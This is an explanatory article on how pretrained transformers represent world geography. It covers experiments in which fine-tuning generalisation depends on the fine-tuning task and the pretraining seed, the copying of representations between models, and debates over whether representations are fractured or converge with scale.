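Park trained six-layer transformers with 128-dimensional activations. When a model had learned all seven tasks, its layer-5 activations at the city codes formed a recognisable map of the world. Because the true coordinates are known, Park could check this map with a linear probe.

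### Teaching new cities through one task

Park then invented 100 more cities in the middle of the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the seven-task model on 100,000 questions from a single task, each involving at least one new city. The data also included 20,000 of the original examples and 256 examples of each task without new cities, so the model continued to train on the other tasks. Park then tested whether the model could answer questions about Atlantis from those other tasks.

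This is close to a change of format, since the model has to use the same locations in questions of a different form. Working out a direction does take a different calculation from working out a distance, but the model had already learned all seven calculations for the original cities.

Park scored each result from 0 (no better than before fine-tuning) to about 1 (as good as for the original cities), using a logarithmic scale for errors. For example, if fine-tuning reduces the error from 1,000 to 100, and the error for the original cities is 10, the score is log(1,000/100) / log(1,000/10) = 0.5.

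The results depended heavily on which task the model learned the new cities from. Training on angle questions improved its answers about Atlantis in every task, but after training on distance questions, it could use Atlantis only in distance questions. Lack of information can't explain this, since the distances to three known cities are enough to locate a new one (unless the three are in a line), and the data contained at least 1,000 distance questions per new city.

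The difference was partly predictable from models that had never seen Atlantis. Park had also trained separate models on one task each and compared their representations using the similarity score CKA. The distance model was the least similar to the rest. The more similar the representations for two tasks were, the more teaching Atlantis through one task tended to help with the other. This is surprising because the model that learned about Atlantis had trained on all seven tasks together and seemed to use one map for all of them.

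Distance questions also interfered with other tasks. Park fine-tuned models on each of the 21 pairs of tasks and expected each model to do as well on every test as the better of its two single-task counterparts. Models trained on pairs that included distance consistently fell short. A model with twice as many numbers per activation had the same problem, so a lack of space in the activations probably isn't the cause.

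To find where the models represented the new cities, Park fitted a probe on 4,000 original cities and applied it to those in Atlantis. The probe's errors were nearly ten times as large in models whose fine-tuning had included distance as in the others. Atlantis's location in the ocean didn't cause these errors, because the probe located its cities as accurately as any others when they were part of the pretraining data. The models trained on distance had evidently learned something about where Atlantis is, but not in the directions that encode the positions of other cities.

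Park suggests that gradient descent on distance questions changes parts of the representation that the other tasks don't use. In tangent-kernel terms, a training step on a distance question about a new city would then barely change the answer to a compass question about that city. Park describes the evidence as correlational, and it comes mostly from one unusual task, so similarity between single-task models may not be a good predictor elsewhere.

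### Same loss, different fine-tuning

In Park's experiment, the same pretrained model generalised well or badly depending on the fine-tuning data. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) instead kept the fine-tuning data fixed and varied the pretrained model. They pretrained 278 similar models on nearly the same world. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data.

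They then fine-tuned every copy on a new task, which was to find the signed angle between the line from one city to a second and the line from a third to a fourth. In each training question, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test questions had the same format but mixed the two groups, so they tested whether the model could handle new combinations of familiar cities. Pretraining had mixed the two groups freely, so a model with one consistent map should have been able to answer them.

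An answer counted as correct if it was within 10° of the true angle. On new questions of the trained kind, median accuracy was 0.89. On mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, even though the final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another.

On mixed questions, 216 of the 278 copies didn't generalise, and only three scored 0.40 or more. Random guessing would score 0.06, but Yang and Park counted only scores above 0.205 as generalisation, because models that had never seen the two groups together could reach 0.20. Each copy's score is its best from any point in fine-tuning, so the results slightly overstate how well the copies did.

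Pretraining loss poorly predicted which copies would succeed. Its correlation with accuracy on mixed questions was −0.41, but only 2 of the 27 copies with the lowest loss were among the 15 that scored at least 0.30. The pretraining seed mattered more than the randomness of fine-tuning. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen copies ten times each, the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variance in the scores.

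Good starting weights don't explain the successes either. Yang and Park paired each of ten copies' starting weights with the data orders of the other nine and pretrained all 90 combinations. A copy's original score didn't predict how well its starting weights would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other starting weights.

### Supplying the map

To test whether the representation causes the difference, Yang and Park supplied the correct map themselves. They used a learned matrix to turn each city's coordinates into a vector of 128 numbers, and added it to the activation at the end of the city's code in every layer after the first. They did this throughout pretraining, fine-tuning and testing. As a control, they gave each city the coordinates of another city:

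| Coordinates supplied | Accuracy on trained kind of question | Accuracy on mixed questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| Shuffled | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| True | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The shuffled coordinates also give every city a consistent label, so the improvement must come from the correct geometry. These models were trained somewhat differently from the 278 copies, so their scores are comparable only with one another.

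A correct map is therefore enough for this task, but the model's accuracy fell to chance or below when Yang and Park removed the supplied coordinates at test time. The experiment doesn't show that the original copies failed because of the maps they had learned.

### Copying a representation

Yang and Park tested this more directly by copying the representation of one of the three best copies, the teacher, into two poor ones. They continued to train the poor copies on ordinary pretraining text, but with a loss that pulled their layer-5 activations towards the teacher's:

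L = ‖h₅(x; recipient) − h₅(x; teacher)‖².

They then fine-tuned the recipients on the new task and kept this loss as an extra term. For comparison, they copied the teacher's behaviour by training the recipients to give the same next-token probabilities on the same text. They also tried both methods on a model whose pretraining data had never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. Accuracy on mixed questions was:

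| Recipient | Fine-tuning only | Behaviour copied | Representation copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| First poor copy | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Second poor copy | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Model with separate groups | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The behavioural copy did bring the models' predictions closer together. Agreement with the teacher on the most likely next token rose from 81% to 83% in one poor copy and to 84% in the other. The predictions were already similar, so there was little behaviour left to transfer. The teacher's advantage came from something that barely showed in its predictions on pretraining text.

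The last row is perhaps the most striking, because ordinary training couldn't repair that kind of model. Yang and Park took models with separate groups and trained them on all seven original tasks with cities from both groups, which supplied exactly the missing relations. When they then fine-tuned these models on the new task, none of 25 runs generalised to mixed questions. The models had formed a separate map for each group, and later examples blurred the two maps without joining them.

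Both stages of the copying were necessary. When Yang and Park removed the extra loss before fine-tuning, one poor copy rose to 0.20 and then fell back to 0.13, and the other reached only 0.10. Fine-tuning apparently eroded the copied representation. Extra pretraining without a teacher didn't help.

The repair was only partial, since the recipients remained well below both the teacher and the 0.90 that true coordinates allowed. Because the method copies everything in the layer-5 activations, it shows that something in the representation matters, but not which part.

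### Holding the representation steady

A model with a poor representation can still learn the questions it is trained on, as the median accuracy of 0.89 shows. Yang and Park suspected that such models succeed by reshaping their representations to fit the fine-tuning data, much like the feature distortion that Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues described in linear networks. Consistent with this, the copies whose weights changed most in fine-tuning tended to generalise worst (a correlation of −0.40).

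They therefore fine-tuned all 278 copies again with a penalty on changes to the layer-5 activations. The penalty compared each model with a recent version of itself, so the representation could change only slowly. Accuracy on the trained kind of question now varied from 0.10 to 0.86, and its correlation with accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.51 to 0.67. Many poor copies could no longer learn even the trained questions.

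This gives a practical test that needs no mixed questions. Under the penalty, accuracy on the trained kind of question separated the copies that generalised from the others with an AUC of 0.95. The penalty is less useful for repairing poor copies. In a closer comparison, a poor copy stayed between 0.06 and 0.09 however Yang and Park applied the penalty, and a strong penalty that tied the model to its original representation made two good copies worse.

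The penalty also complicates the claim that representations decide the results of ordinary fine-tuning. Yang and Park used 274 of the copies in turn as teachers for one poor copy, and the poor copy's score correlated at 0.70 with the teacher's own score under the penalty. But in a smaller experiment with 29 teachers, the recipients' gains correlated at −0.21 with the teachers' scores under ordinary fine-tuning. A copy's score under ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems to depend on both how good its representation was and how much fine-tuning reshapes it.

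### Two small language models

The developers of Pythia, a family of open-weight language models, have released ten versions each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M that differ only in their random seed. Yang and Park fine-tuned these models on invented facts about 400 people, each of whom lives in a city that belongs to a country. The training text stated all the facts separately, but included the question of which country a person lives in for only 240 of the people. Yang and Park then tested the models on this question for the other 160. As with the cities, the models had seen the question format in training but not the combinations in the test.

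The worst version of Pythia-160M answered 22.2% of the test questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning. When Yang and Park pulled its activations at layer 10 (of 12) towards those of a stronger version, accuracy rose to 40.3%. Pulling them towards the model's own original activations, which only restrains change, gave 25.6%, so most of the gain came from the stronger version's representation. At layer 2, pulling towards the stronger version's activations worked no better than pulling towards the model's own.

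The method also worked in Pythia-410M, but only in deep layers and with a weak pull. At layers 20 and 22 (of 24), one poor version's score rose from 27.8% to between 47% and 56%. An earlier attempt at layers 8 and 12 with a stronger pull did no better than the control. A developer would therefore have to search for settings that work and would need a better version of the same model to copy from.

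### Can we recognise a good representation?

Identifying a good pretrained model before fine-tuning it would be much more useful. Yang and Park tried several measures of the layer-5 representation, including how accurately a linear probe could read the cities' coordinates and how well a probe fitted on one group worked on the other. None had a correlation with accuracy on mixed questions above 0.16 in absolute value. So even a probe that transfers from the Americas to the rest of the world is a poor predictor of whether fine-tuning will teach the model to combine the two groups.

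A probe for the answer itself was a better predictor. Yang and Park ran the pretrained models on questions from the new task, which the models had never seen, and fitted a linear probe to read the correct angle from the activation where the answer should begin. The probe's accuracy correlated at 0.32 with the models' scores after ordinary fine-tuning and at 0.64 with their scores under the penalty. Even so, the 10% of copies with the best probe results included only 7 of the 15 that scored at least 0.30. The probe also needs labelled examples of the new task, so it can't rate a pretrained model for every later use.

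### Disorder behind good performance

Models with similar losses can differ this much, which fits the hypothesis in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with separate mechanisms, such as one for counting pencils and another for counting chickens. It is entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with one another. A model that stores a fact separately for each way of asking about it would have a fractured representation.

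Kumar, Clune and colleagues take their main evidence from small networks that each draw a single picture. The network receives the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so one image shows everything the network does, and another can show the activity of any neuron inside it. One of these networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers then used gradient descent to train a network with the same architecture, but random starting weights, to draw the same skull.

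The two pictures are effectively identical, but the networks produce them differently. In the evolved network, the left and right halves of the picture are symmetrical from an early layer onwards, whereas in the trained network they become symmetrical only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network may make the skull wink or open its mouth, while changing one in the trained network distorts the picture.

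This comparison is weak evidence about fine-tuning, which changes all the weights together to reduce an error. Yang and Park fine-tuned the models and then intervened on the representations, so their experiments are more relevant. Their results also suggest that ordinary training doesn't always produce poor representations, since a few of the 278 copies did fairly well with the same method.

The evidence for fracture in large language models is mostly indirect. Kumar, Clune and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake, but they point out that the larger model may have unified its ways of counting or may just have learned enough separate ones to cover every case.

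### Do representations converge?

A more optimistic view is that better models come to represent the world in the same way. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that this happens because few representations can support many tasks, larger models are more likely to find the best ones, and training favours simple solutions. They compared 78 vision models by checking whether two models place the same images close together, and found that models that could do more tasks were more similar to one another. When language models were given captions of the pictures, the better ones also matched vision models more closely in which items they represented as similar.

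Agreement between language and vision models reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with large differences still to explain.

Some measures of similarity also rise with model size for purely statistical reasons. If two unrelated models each produced 4,096 random numbers per input for 1,024 inputs, their CKA would be about 4,096 / (4,096 + 1,024) = 0.8. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for this by shuffling the inputs of one model many times and measuring how similar the models appear by chance. After the correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between the share of nearest neighbours two models have in common and that ability stayed near 0.85. They conclude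 that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that these measures differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they measure local or global structure.

Park's small models support part of the argument about tasks. The CKA between models trained on single tasks was sometimes as low as 0.48, but between models trained on pairs of tasks it was always above 0.84, even when the pairs had no task in common. Chance explains little of this similarity, because Park compared activations of 256 numbers (two positions of 128 each) over thousands of cities, and random numbers would give a CKA of only about 0.05.

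But this kind of convergence doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will generalise. Suppose one model has a correct map of the world, and another has the same map with the Americas rotated by 90°. Nearly every city has the same nearest neighbours in both, so the models would look well aligned by the measure that survives Gröger and colleagues' correction. Yet the second map gives the wrong angle between a line in Brazil and a line in France. A model with that map could answer every question within the Americas and every question within the rest of the world, and still fail on questions that combine the two.

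If representations converged with scale in the ways that matter for fine-tuning, the pretraining seed should matter less in larger models. The two sizes of Pythia show no sign of this. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the test questions ranged from 21% to 32% across the ten versions of Pythia-160M, and from 30% to 54% across those of Pythia-410M. But both models are tiny by current standards, and each version was fine-tuned only once for these results.
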